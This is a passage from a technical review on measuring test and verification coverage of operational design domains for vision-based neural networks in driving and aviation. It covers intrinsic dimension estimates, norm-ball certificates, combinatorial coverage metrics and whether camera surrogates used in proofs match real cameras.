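In *Measures of Complexity for Large Scale Image Datasets*, Rahane and Subramanian (2020) applied the same estimator to driving images and obtained 11.4 for Cityscapes, 11.9 for the India Driving Dataset, 13.7 for Berkeley Deep Drive and 30.1 for Mapillary Vistas. The first three contain dashcam-style pictures, while Vistas also includes mobile phone photographs. The Vistas estimate had high variance.

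These figures may well be too low. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, tested the same type of estimator on 500 points sampled from spheres of known dimension. The estimates were 4.8 for a 5-dimensional sphere, 8.3 for 10 dimensions and 13.5 for 20. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension rises, and note that researchers usually treat such estimates as lower bounds.

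Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found that random noise instead raised the dimension estimates, and that larger samples did not correct this. Estimators also disagree about real images. Eight estimators returned values from 3.5 to 25.7 for 698 pictures of a sculpted face. The expected dimension is 3, because only the camera position and lighting are thought to vary.

Dimension estimates made inside a neural network have these problems too. Chawda, Vierling and Berns (2022), in *Dimensionality of data sets in object detection networks*, estimated the dimension of KITTI driving images from the values that object detectors compute. But Schulte and Rügamer prove that in most common networks the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next, whereas the estimates often increase. A change in such an estimate may therefore reflect something other than dimension.

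A single intrinsic dimension may not describe a whole dataset. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) reports different dimensions for different classes of image and concludes that images are better described as lying on several separate surfaces. In driving data, images of an empty highway at noon presumably vary in fewer ways than images of a crowded junction.

### How many balls a cover would need

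As a toy model, suppose the data manifold is a flat k-dimensional cube with sides of length L, lined up with the pixel axes. An L∞ ball of radius ε covers a piece of it with sides of 2ε, so a full cover takes about

(L / 2ε)^k

balls. With L = 1 and 2ε = 16/255, this is 15.9^k.

| Dimension k | Where the value comes from | Balls needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Face pictures, from the three things thought to vary | 4,000 |
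| 10 | Round number near the lowest driving estimates | 10^12 |
| 13.7 | Berkeley Deep Drive estimate | 3 × 10^16 |
| 26 | High CIFAR-10 and low ImageNet estimates | 2 × 10^31 |
| 43 | High ImageNet estimate | 5 × 10^51 |

These numbers are far smaller than the 10^3694 balls needed to fill the pixel space of 32-by-32 colour images. Even so, if each proof took one second, the cover for k = 10 would take 34 years on 1,000 processors, while the cover for k = 3 would take just over an hour on a single processor. A complete cover is therefore realistic only if images vary in just a few ways.

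An error in k greatly changes the estimated number of balls because k is an exponent. If the true dimension is 20 and the estimator returns 13.5, the developer expects to need about 10^16 balls but actually needs about 10^24.

The toy model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it spreads images evenly over the cube. A shuttle that repeats one route would produce some images far more often than others, and placing balls around those common images would raise the covered fraction fastest. If driving images lie on several surfaces, nearly all the balls in a full cover would go to the surface with the highest dimension, even though few of the images encountered while driving may lie on it.

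The model is too optimistic in other respects. It assumes that the verifier can certify every ball, which is impossible where the correct class changes. It also assumes that realistic images lie exactly on the surface, but sensor noise moves every photograph off it.

Camera noise alone can put a second photograph of an unchanging scene outside the first one's ball. Suppose a parked car takes two photographs of such a scene at 84 by 28 pixels, and each of the 7,056 values has independent Gaussian noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of one 8-bit level, every value in the second photograph is within 8/255 of the same value in the first about 99.99% of the time. If the standard deviation is two levels, about 33 values are expected to differ by more than 8/255, and the second photograph is practically never in the first one's ball.

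In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) describe the images a robust classifier has to handle as a tube containing every point within ε of the manifold. Unlike the manifold, the tube has as many dimensions as pixel space. They prove that, with realistic amounts of data, a classifier can be correct throughout the balls around its training images without being robust throughout the tube.

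L2 balls that cover every noise-free image can still miss nearly all the noisy versions permitted by the same radius. Suppose the noise-free images form a straight line in 3,072 dimensions, and their noisy versions fill the tube of points within ε of that line. If balls of radius ε are centred every ε/5 along the line, each point on it is inside about ten balls. But halfway between two neighbouring centres, the balls fill only 0.99^1535.5 of the tube's cross-section, or about two ten-millionths.

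### A lane marking that moves by one pixel

The toy model also sets L to 1, the full range of a pixel value. A straight line along one pixel axis can't be longer than that, but moving a camera produces a curved path through pixel space, which can be.

Suppose a white lane marking has a pixel value of 0.8 and the asphalt beside it 0.2. If the camera shifts enough to move the marking's edge by one pixel, the values along the edge change by 0.6. That is about 19 times the radius of 8/255 (about 0.03), so the ball around the first image excludes the second, although the lane and the correct steering command have barely changed.

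If each pixel averages the light that falls on it, the edge can move by only 0.05 pixels before the image leaves the ball. In an image 84 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, a marking 5 metres ahead shifts that far when the camera moves 6 millimetres sideways. In an image 640 pixels wide, it shifts that far when the camera moves less than a millimetre.

The simulated car that Ghalan and colleagues studied has 0.668 metres of room on either side. Covering that range of sideways positions would take more than 100 balls, even with the heading, the point along the road and the lighting fixed. The toy model allows only 16 balls in each of ten directions, or about 10^12 in total. With 107 in each direction, the total would be about 10^20.

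The radius would have to increase to 0.6 for the ball around the first image to include the shifted view. The ball would then also contain an image of the road with no marking, because the pixel values of paint and asphalt differ by exactly 0.6. A network that has to follow the marking can't give the same output for all these images.

Pixel distance therefore ranks changes in a way that makes little sense for driving. By this measure, a small camera movement changes the image more than a faint pattern spread over the entire picture, and at least as much as removing the lane marking.

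### How far apart real images lie

Measurements on standard datasets also suggest that new images rarely fall inside existing balls. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) computed the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class, then compared the smallest distance in each dataset with the radius typical in robustness research.

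| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Subset of ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures for SVHN and ImageNet leave out a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether a classifier could be both accurate and robust. The gaps are large enough that balls of the usual radius around images of different classes do not overlap, so a classifier could in principle be right throughout all of them. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) uses the same measure to study random corruptions instead of deliberate attacks.

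The gaps between classes make coverage seem less likely. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, which makes more than a billion pairs from different classes, and no pair is closer than 0.212. These gaps don't rule out coverage, because a new image could still lie close to a training image of its own class, and Yang and colleagues did not measure those distances. Their datasets also contain no driving scenes.

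The reasoning that gives the intrinsic dimension k also gives a rough estimate of how many images would be needed. If N images leave a typical new image at distance T from its nearest neighbour, reducing that distance to ε takes about N × (T/ε)^k images. Suppose the typical distance in CIFAR-10, counting all classes, is also 0.212. Reducing it to 0.031 would take about 4 × 10^15 images if k is 13, and about 10^26 if k is 26.

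A developer could measure the covered fraction on driving video by certifying frames from one set of drives and counting how many frames from other drives lie inside at least one certified ball. Counting needs no further verifier runs, and a computer can reject most pairs of frames after comparing a few pixels. No published study appears to have done this.

The held-out frames must come from different drives from the certified frames. If the developer shuffles all the frames before splitting them, some held-out frames will have been taken a thirtieth of a second after a certified frame, while the car was stopped at the same red light. With a low-noise camera, many of these could fall inside the certified ball, and the measured coverage would mostly reflect how often the car stands still.

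### Joining overlapping certificates

If single balls are too small, they can be combined. *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a classifier must give the same answer throughout two overlapping certified balls, because an image in the overlap belongs to both. The two balls therefore form one larger certified region.

A nearby point's certified ball can enlarge the certified radius around an image. If a point at distance s from the image has a certified radius r₂, the image has a radius of at least r₂ − s. For example, suppose an image has a radius of 0.5 and a neighbour 0.2 away has a radius of 0.8. The neighbour's ball contains every point within 0.6 of the image, so the image's radius rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A third ball on the opposite side of the image can extend the radius a little further.

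On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, this improved the radius for more than 80% of images and increased it by about 5% on average. Cullen and colleagues tested only the L2 norm. Using more than three balls is impractical because the weakest points then form a surface, and the number of balls needed to enclose it grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

Increasing the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions by 5% multiplies its volume by about 10^65, but reduces the number of balls needed to cover a 26-dimensional manifold by a factor of only 3.6.

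Joining overlapping balls into one region also doesn't raise the coverage ratio by itself, because the ratio already counts the union of all certified regions. Any increase comes from certifying the extra balls, and Cullen and colleagues choose those to increase the radius around one image rather than to cover other road images.

The method also works less well for steering than for classification, because overlapping balls must share a class, while differences in steering can add up from ball to ball. If the command anywhere in a ball differs by at most τ from the command at its centre, the commands at the centres of two overlapping balls can differ by up to 2τ. Over a chain of ten balls, the commands at the first and last centres can differ by up to 18τ.

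### Regions built from clusters of data

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses the data to set the size of each region. The method first sorts the labelled images into as many clusters as there are labels, then keeps splitting any cluster with mixed labels until every cluster has only one label. Each cluster's radius is the distance from its centre to its most distant member.

A verifier then checks the region around each centre, one wrong label at a time. A region is completely safe if the network assigns none of the wrong labels anywhere in it. Ruling out only some of the wrong labels can also be useful. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a traffic-light classifier that must never mistake green for red, although mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable.

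The method was tested on handwritten digits and on a collision-avoidance network for unmanned aircraft. Some regions were completely safe, while others were safe only for particular labels. Each region contains a group of known images rather than the surroundings of one, so it seems more likely to contain new images.

The method assumes that every input in a region should have the same label, but checks this only for the known images. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that the edge of a cluster may lie where data are sparse and the correct label may differ. A proof there could certify a wrong label, and a counterexample could be an image that the network classifies correctly.

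Driving makes this assumption harder to satisfy. Two views of the same sign from different distances can have very different pixel values, so a cluster has to be either small or wide enough to include images of other things. A steering network has no class labels, so a developer would first have to group its commands into ranges.

### Dividing up a learned description of images

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl train a variational autoencoder instead of using pixel distance. An encoder network compresses each image into a few numbers, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them. The space of these numbers, called the latent space, serves as a learned version of the data manifold.

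They divide each latent dimension into bins that contain equal shares of the training images. Manifold Combination Coverage is then

(number of bin combinations that contain a test image) / (number of possible combinations).

Dividing each of seven dimensions into five bins gives 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations, and using six bins gives 279,936. Byun and colleagues limited each set of tests to 10,000 images, so coverage could not exceed 12.8% with five bins or 3.6% with six.

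One of their datasets contains dashcam images from the online school Udacity, labelled with the correct steering angles. For three steering networks, test sets chosen using this coverage had 1.8 to 3.7 times the failure rate of random sets. The test images came from different circumstances than the training images, which favours a method that selects novel images. On handwritten digits, the method found fewer failures than random selection.

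The figure counts tests, so one image covers a combination even if the network fails on other images in it. To replace the tests with proofs, a verifier would have to analyse the decoder and the driving network together across a whole combination, as in the braking system. Each bin holds a fifth or a sixth of the training images, so the range of images would be wide and the bounds probably loose.

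The method also assumes that the seven numbers preserve what matters for the task. Seven is well below the lowest driving estimate of 11.4, so the encoder probably loses some real differences between images. If it drops a distant pedestrian, scenes with and without the pedestrian fall into the same combination, and testing either one counts as covering both.

### Dividing up images by the network's behaviour

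In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) use a mathematical analysis of the classifier's layers to partition the space of input images into classification clusters and equivalence classes. They then use statistical tests based on these classes to estimate the probability of a remaining classification error, with an upper confidence limit.

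The classes cover all of pixel space by construction, including static and images that nobody has recorded. But belonging to a class doesn't make the network's output for an image correct or stable. The result is a limit on how often errors occur, so it depends on the test images being representative of future ones. Because the classes depend on the network's layers and weights, a developer has to derive them again after retraining.

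Peleska and colleagues developed the method for obstacle detection on driverless freight trains, where an error estimate can be used in a calculation for the whole system. They consider a design with three redundant modules, each with two channels, that accepts a result only if all three modules agree. Otherwise the train goes into a safe state. For trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, they calculate that this design can keep dangerous failures below one per 10 million hours if the channels fail independently.

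Rare classes remain difficult to test. If one image in a million belongs to a class, a developer needs about three million independent random images for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

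## How the choice of conditions and bins determines the figure

Dividing the domain by conditions that people can name, such as weather, road type and speed, gives cells that stay the same when the developer retrains the network. The developer splits each condition into bins (single values or ranges), and every combination of bins is a cell. Coverage is the share of cells that contain evidence. But the developer chooses both the conditions and the bins, and these choices can move coverage from almost zero to 100% while the evidence stays the same.

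### Four tests that score 100% or almost nothing

Suppose the list has 20 attributes with four values each. The full grid has 4^20 cells, or about 1.1 × 10^12. A developer who only wants every pair of values to appear together in some test has 3,040 combinations to cover, because there are 190 pairs of attributes and 16 combinations of values for each pair.

Suppose the developer runs four tests, and every attribute takes its first value in the first test, its second value in the second, and so on. The score depends entirely on what the developer counts.

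| What has to appear in some test | Number to cover | Share the four tests cover |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 80 | 100% |
| Every pair of values | 3,040 | 25% |
| Every triple of values | 72,960 | 6.25% |
| Every full combination | 1.1 × 10^12 | 3.6 × 10^-10 % |

Covering all the pairs doesn't take many more tests. Some test always covers at least a sixteenth of the pairs still missing, so 125 well-chosen tests are enough. They cover 100% of the pairs and about 10^-8 % of the full combinations.

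Published figures show the same effect. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2026) described encounters with pedestrians and cyclists by five parameters with 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 bins. Their index averages the share of bins tried for each parameter, and just over 1,000 simulated scenarios scored 100%. Nine scenarios could have achieved the same score, because no parameter has more than nine bins. The five parameters make 15,120 cells, and 1,000 scenarios can reach at most about 7% of them. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report that they tested 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical.

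*WM-Cov* (2026), a coverage measure for simulated driving tests, combines single-value and pairwise coverage using a weight that the designer sets. Scoring the four tests above this way would give 92.5% with a weight of 0.9 on single values and 32.5% with a weight of 0.1.

The case for counting pairs or triples comes from ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which tests of two- to four-way combinations found more than 90% of failures. This evidence is weaker for neural networks, which may fail on combinations that no programmer wrote a rule for. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, warn that a combination of factors can be dangerous even if the developer has dealt with each one separately.

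### k-projection coverage

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, put these counts into one definition and added weights. For a chosen k, their measure looks at every set of k attributes and every combination of values that those attributes can take:

coverage = Σ min(images in the combination, images required) / Σ images required.

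The number of images required for a combination of values is the product of the weights that experts give to those values. If night has a weight of 3 and rain a weight of 2, rain at night needs six images, and a seventh adds nothing to the score.

The paper's example has six images and three attributes with three values each. Three images share one cell, two share another, and one is alone in a third. The cells have no values in common. If every value has a weight of 2, coverage is 15/18 (83%) for k = 1 and 18/108 (17%) for k = 2. For k = 3, which counts full combinations, the definition gives 6/216 (3%).

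The coverage figure also depends on the weights. With all weights set to 1, the six images cover 3 of 27 full combinations, or 11%. Raising the weights of two values to 3 lowers coverage to 5/75, or 7%, even though one of the covered combinations includes both values.

Keeping k small limits the number of images needed. Covering every full combination takes a number that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. For a fixed k, the number is at most

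C(n, k) × v^k × β^k,

where n is the number of attributes, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them, v is the number of values for each, and β is the largest weight. This grows only polynomially. (For 20 attributes, Cheng and colleagues print totals of about 3.5 billion full combinations and 1,710 pairs. Those are the totals for three values per attribute, whereas their definition implies four.)

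Constraints on which conditions can occur together make coverage difficult even to calculate. For example, a car can't drive in the second lane of a one-lane road, so that combination shouldn't count against the developer. Cheng and colleagues prove that computing exact coverage of full combinations is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. If coverage is measured over combinations of only k conditions, with k fixed, a program only has to check whether each small combination can occur, which puts the problem in NP. Without constraints, this calculation takes polynomial time.

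Choosing the fewest extra tests is easy for k = 1 without constraints. For k = 3, even deciding whether one new test could raise coverage to a given figure is NP-hard. Cheng and colleagues therefore use an integer-programming solver to propose the scenario that would raise coverage most. *ComOpT* (2021) chooses simulated driving scenarios in a similar way.

One prototype measured coverage for a network that detects vehicles ahead. It described each scene by one of three kinds of weather and five two-way attributes: straight or curved road, one or two lanes, current lane, vehicle ahead or not, and oncoming vehicle or not. Starting from five images, the solver proposed six more scenarios, which the CARLA simulator rendered. The 11 images together covered every possible pair of values. There are 96 full combinations, of which 72 are possible, and the same images covered at most 11 of those 72,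 or about 15%.

### Finer bins and longer lists

Halving the width of every bin drastically reduces a test-based coverage figure. With ten parameters and three bins each, there are 59,049 cells, and 10,000 tests in different cells cover 17% of them. With six bins each, there are about 60 million cells, and the same tests cover 0.017%.

No standard specifies how fine the bins should be. ISO/PAS 8800, a standard on AI in road vehicles, requires well-defined coverage of the domain but leaves the boundaries to more specific standards or expert judgment, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025). *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) notes that very fine bins produce redundant tests, while any division leaves untested gaps that may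 hide a safety violation.

The list of attributes affects the figure just as much. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) puts the ISO 34503 taxonomy in machine-readable form, with lane markings that can be clear, blurred, temporary or absent. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) simplifies the same standard, dropping wind and temperature. It also has no separate entry for lane markings, because it assumes that a system able to drive on a type of road can handle the markings usually found there. A developer who tested only on clear markings could score 100% with the shorter list but no more than 25% with the longer one.

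Categories for recorded driving are equally flexible. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, searched more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways for ten kinds of scenario, such as one vehicle cutting in ahead of another. At least one kind was present in about 75% of the recorded moments. Adding the category "no leading vehicle" would raise this to 100%. The addition may be reasonable, since driving with nobody ahead is a real situation, but it would not make the recordings any more varied. The original 75% was useful mainly for showing where to look for missing categories.

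### A coverage method from aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers of AI systems to show that their test data cover the whole ODD, but does not say how. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure and applies it to VerticalCAS, which advises pilots how to change their rate of climb or descent to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe an encounter: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the two aircraft are closest, and the previous advisory.

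The procedure begins by merging related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. Stefani and colleagues skipped this step because VerticalCAS has so few variables. They then looked for dependencies between parameters and separated the ones that follow from physics from the ones that would have to be estimated from data. Physical dependencies can become constraints that remove cells from the grid.

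One of their constraints removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to meet. The other aircraft flies level in all their scenarios, and their own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute. A conflict means coming within 100 feet, so with τ seconds left, only altitude differences of up to

100 + 53.3τ feet

matter. At 10 seconds the limit is 633 feet, and after about 26 seconds it reaches the edge of the ODD at 1,500 feet. The other constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

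The next step is to choose the bins, which should be narrower where a parameter has more influence on safety. For example, time might need finer bins while the pilot can still react than in the last second before a collision. In the case study, however, Stefani and colleagues assumed criticality was constant, so all bins for a given variable have the same width: 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second of time. The study therefore doesn't show how much dividing by criticality would save.

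In the last step, a cell counts as covered if at least one recorded data point falls in it. The program also lists the empty cells so that engineers can create scenarios for them. The data came from earlier simulations that were not designed for coverage.

| Grid | Cells | Cells with data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | At most 58,095 | At most 0.11% |
| One bin each for the previous advisory and the other aircraft's vertical speed | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
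| After applying the constraints | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The first row's upper limit follows from the second row. The other aircraft always flies level, so each of the 6,455 cells corresponds to at most nine cells with data in the full grid, one for each possible previous advisory.

Merging bins therefore raised coverage at least thirtyfold without any new simulations. The constraints then lowered coverage because they removed more than two-thirds of the cells with data. Even so, the developer was closer to finishing, with 74,415 empty cells left to fill instead of 185,545.

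Stefani and colleagues say that the constraints preserve every safety-relevant combination. Their claim is convincing for the altitude limit, which assumes the fastest possible approach, but less so for aircraft that are moving apart. An aircraft descending below another is safe only if it keeps descending. If the network wrongly advised a climb, it could cause a conflict, and the constraint removes the cells where a test would reveal that error.

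### What would change for road vehicles

Road attributes are often categories with no natural order, such as road type or type of road user. The aviation method doesn't handle these unless the developer can convert them into an ordered scale, as with time of day and light level.

Physical constraints would still help with speed and distance, but they would remove fewer cells because other road users change speed and direction. In the aviation example, if the other aircraft could also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the altitude limit would reach 1,500 feet after 13 seconds instead of 26.

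Relationships between weather, traffic and time of day are mostly statistical, so they show which combinations are rare, not which are impossible. Stefani and colleagues would remove rare combinations only if the certification authority agreed. Koopman and Fratrik are wary of removing them because events that are unlikely for one vehicle happen often across a large fleet. If a combination occurs once in a million hours of driving, a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day will meet it about every ten days.

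The largest difference is how much the inputs within a cell vary. VerticalCAS considers only five variables of an encounter, so a cell in the full grid confines its input to a narrow range. A cell such as "urban road, rain, night" contains an enormous variety of camera images, so one test provides much less information about the rest of the cell.

*Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) presents a related method, still in development, for cars and drones. The method describes an ODD as a set of scenarios, excludes meaningless ones such as a car crossing a highway, and links each remaining scenario to the images that show it. It checks separately whether every scenario has an image, whether each has enough images, and whether the distribution is unbiased. Rabe has not yet evaluated the method on the driving datasets KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes.

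### A tyre-noise detector with too many combinations

The same problem arose in a Porsche project with a much simpler task. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem et al., 2021) describes a classifier that uses microphones in the wheel housings to detect whether the road is dry. The car adapts its chassis control to the classifier's output, so the dangerous mistake is to report a dry road when it isn't.

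The team listed everything that could affect the sound, including the tyre's rubber mixture, pressure and dimensions, the road surface, and the medium through which the sound travels. Even with only realistic values for each property, there were too many combinations to test, so experts judged which ones mattered. They kept only the smallest and largest tyre sizes, and dropped other combinations where they could find no effect beyond those of the individual properties.

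The classifier, which isn't a neural network, compares features of the sound with a stored pattern for a dry road and reports "dry" only if the two are close enough. Burton and colleagues found no region where a small change in one feature could drastically change the output. This smoothness justified considering even fewer dimensions in the coverage analysis, and running fewer field tests, for factors such as tread depth.

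If a classifier's score varies smoothly, a test result also applies to conditions near the one tested. Suppose the score changes by at most 0.1 per millimetre of tread depth, and a test at 5 mm passes with a margin of 0.3. If nothing else changes, the decision stays the same between 2 and 8 mm. Burton and colleagues argued qualitatively and did not compute such limits. They contrasted their classifier with neural networks, for which a developer would need a certificate over the range of tread depths to justify the same cut.

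The team left open how detailed the list of properties needs to be. They checked the list against field tests and revised it whenever a result didn't fit the listed properties.

### Tested cells and proved cells

A cell can count as covered because one test fell in it or because a verifier has proved the car safe for every state and image in it. Stefani and colleagues stress that a test shows only that someone has tried the region, not that the system behaves correctly there. By their definition, a cell counts as covered even if its only test ended in a collision.

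*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) uses a stricter ratio, the verified volume of the scenario space divided by its total volume. Individual tests don't increase this figure, however many are run, because each test covers a single point, which has no volume.

Suppose a developer divides two parameters into ten bins each, proves 10 of the 100 cells safe and runs one successful test in each of 60 others. Adding the two gives 70% coverage. If the developer halves the width of every bin, there are 400 cells. The proofs now cover 40 of them, still 10%, but the tests cover only 60, or 15%, and the total drops to 25%. Halving the bins again brings it to 13.75%. As the bins get finer, the total approaches the 10% that was proved safe.

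Someone who sees only the 70% can't tell whether it consists mostly of proofs or of single tests. The combined figure also gives the developer a reason to avoid proofs, because a quick simulation raises it as much as a proof that takes hours. Reporting separate figures for proved cells, cells with a failure, cells with only successful tests, and empty cells avoids both problems.

Cheng and colleagues suggest using their coverage measure to select scenarios and formal verification to measure robustness within each one. But if the verifier certifies only a norm ball around one image, nearly all the other images in that scenario's cell remain uncertified.

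The proved share depends on the list of attributes but not on bin width. If all the proofs assume a dry road and the developer adds a rain attribute with three levels, including no rain, a proved share of 10% falls to 3.3%.

### Human descriptions and arrays of numbers

People define attributes such as rain and road type, and a network may not divide the world in the same way. Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that a network's domain consists of arrays of numbers, so relying too heavily on a human description leads to false confidence. Conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, may not be the ones that are hard for the network. In one of their examples, a detector mistook street art on a building for a bus. An ODD that lists weather and road types would not lead anyone to look for that error.

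They expect that adding detail to the ODD or testing more unusual cases will at best fix a few more gaps. They suggest instead starting with a human description for the design, then examining the trained network to find where it actually works. They are unsure whether this is feasible. The results would need translating back into terms that safety engineers can use, and could change with each retraining.

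The main argument for human descriptions is that other people can check them. ISO 34503, the *Road Vehicles* standard on ODDs, groups attributes under scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other road users. An assessor can see that a developer has excluded blurred lane markings and ask what the car does when it meets them. Skoglund and colleagues made their version readable by people and software, so software can reject invalid entries, such as a lane width outside the permitted range.

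A public list also helps developers notice what they have forgotten. Koopman and Fratrik's list includes glare, toll booths, out-of-date maps and blue stop signs, yet they call it "almost certainly incomplete". This partly supports Ryan and McDermid's point, since no one can audit an attribute that nobody has thought of.

The disagreement matters most when one test has to represent a whole cell, because the network may respond very differently to two images in it. A proof over the whole cell doesn't rely on one test being representative. People can read the cell's description, but the verifier works with the numbers that the network receives. Ghalan and colleagues used this approach to find that a steering network exceeded its average tolerance in partial fog but not in full fog. However, if nobody has listed street art as a condition, the image model won't draw any, and the verifier could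 prove a cell safe even though a painted wall on a real street would fool the network.

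## Whether proofs about rendered or generated images hold for a real camera

Proofs over fog strengths, speeds and distances all use a camera surrogate, a model that supplies images in place of the camera. They cover every image that the surrogate produces for a cell, but a real camera may produce others in the same conditions, such as an image of a painted wall.

### What has to match

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, developed the procedure that resolved every cell of the greyscale braking problem. They write the camera as a function h(s, ξ), where s is the vehicle's state and ξ stands for everything else that affects the image, such as lighting and weather. The surrogate is g(s, z), where z is a list of latent variables that can take any value in a box Z. The proof for a cell covers every image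 g(s, z) with z in Z. It carries over to the camera if

{h(s, ξ) for every ξ} lies within {g(s, z) for every z in Z}

at every state the car passes through, not only at those in the starting cell.

Extra images in the surrogate's set make the proof harder but don't invalidate it. The danger is that the set omits images a real camera can produce, because the proof doesn't apply to them.

Sensor noise alone makes it almost impossible for generated images to match real ones exactly, but a proof can hold for a real camera without an exact match. If the brake command for every real image lies within the range that the verifier computed from the generated images, the car's movement stays within the computed bounds, however different the images look.

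Most of this research uses a simulated camera. The surrogate may differ from the simulator, which may differ from a real camera. The error figures for the braking surrogates measure only the difference between surrogate and simulator.

### Four kinds of surrogate

| Surrogate | Variation it includes | Variation it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Blended pairs of renders (Ghalan and colleagues) | Strength of one condition at each recorded position | Positions in between, combined conditions, sensor noise |
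| GAN with noise inputs (Cai and colleagues) | Distance, and whatever the noise inputs happen to change | Unknown, because the inputs have no physical meaning |
| Deterministic decoder (Geng and colleagues) | Distance and speed | Lighting, weather, sensor noise |
| Decoder with physical latent variables (Akinwande and colleagues) | Distance and speed, and the sun's height from 0 to 90 degrees | Weather, the obstacle's appearance, sensor noise |

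When two paired renders are blended, the image at either end of the blend is exactly what the simulated camera recorded. Ghalan and colleagues also considered real photographs. The ACDC dataset pairs each photograph taken in bad conditions with a clear view of the same place, but the two come from separate drives, so a blend would mix changes in viewpoint and scene with the change in weather.

The noise inputs of a GAN are hard to relate to an ODD. Those in the braking GAN vary between −0.01 and 0.01, and those in the earlier aircraft-taxiing study between −0.8 and 0.8, but nobody can tell from these numbers whether the images include dusk or wet asphalt. The proof misses real images if the range is too narrow, and the verifier has to cover images no camera would take if it is too wide.

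Geng and colleagues avoid this by having no noise inputs. For ten starting boxes in their braking problem, the computed range of the safety score averaged 0.48 metres wide, compared with 1.83 metres for a GAN. Some of the narrowing comes from leaving out variation that a real camera would record. If the training images showed the same state in several kinds of light, a decoder trained to minimise squared pixel error would also tend towards their average, which may not look like any of them.

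With physical latent variables, a developer can write a range into an ODD, such as "sun between 0 and 90 degrees above the horizon". In the design that Akinwande and colleagues use, the sun's height rescales and shifts whole layers of the picture, while the vehicle's state determines the picture's geometry. This suits overall brightness better than shadows, which change shape as the sun sinks. The verifier also lets the sun's height change freely at every time step, which the real sun can't do. Covering these extra cases takes more computing time but doesn't weaken the proof.

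### How closely the generated images match

Akinwande and colleagues compared the surrogates with 2,487 simulator images that they had not used to train their own decoder. The table gives the root-mean-square pixel error, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the structural similarity. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images, and equals 1 when the images are identical.

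| Braking surrogate | Weights | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Greyscale decoder | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Colour GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Colour decoder | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The comparison somewhat favours the decoders. The colour decoder received the sun's actual height for each image, while the GANs' noise inputs stayed at the middle of their range. The GANs' training images are also unpublished, so they may have shown different scenes.

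Even the smallest of these errors, 0.118, is about 30 of the 255 brightness steps, whereas a radius of 8 steps is already fairly large for a certificate. The most complete proof, which gives every cell a verdict in the greyscale problem, also uses the GAN with the least similar images (a similarity of 0.449).

These figures are averages, but a proof needs every camera image to have a match. A surrogate could score well on average and still fail to match every image with the sun shining straight into the lens. The test also produced only one image for each real one, so it doesn't show whether different noise inputs to a GAN would have produced a closer match.

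### Images that look alike but steer differently

The Koschmieder model, the fog formula that Ghalan and colleagues abandoned, was attractive because its one adjustable number has a physical meaning. It also matched the simulator's fog fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in pixel values on the road (R² = 0.848), but the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. Formulas for night failed in the same way.

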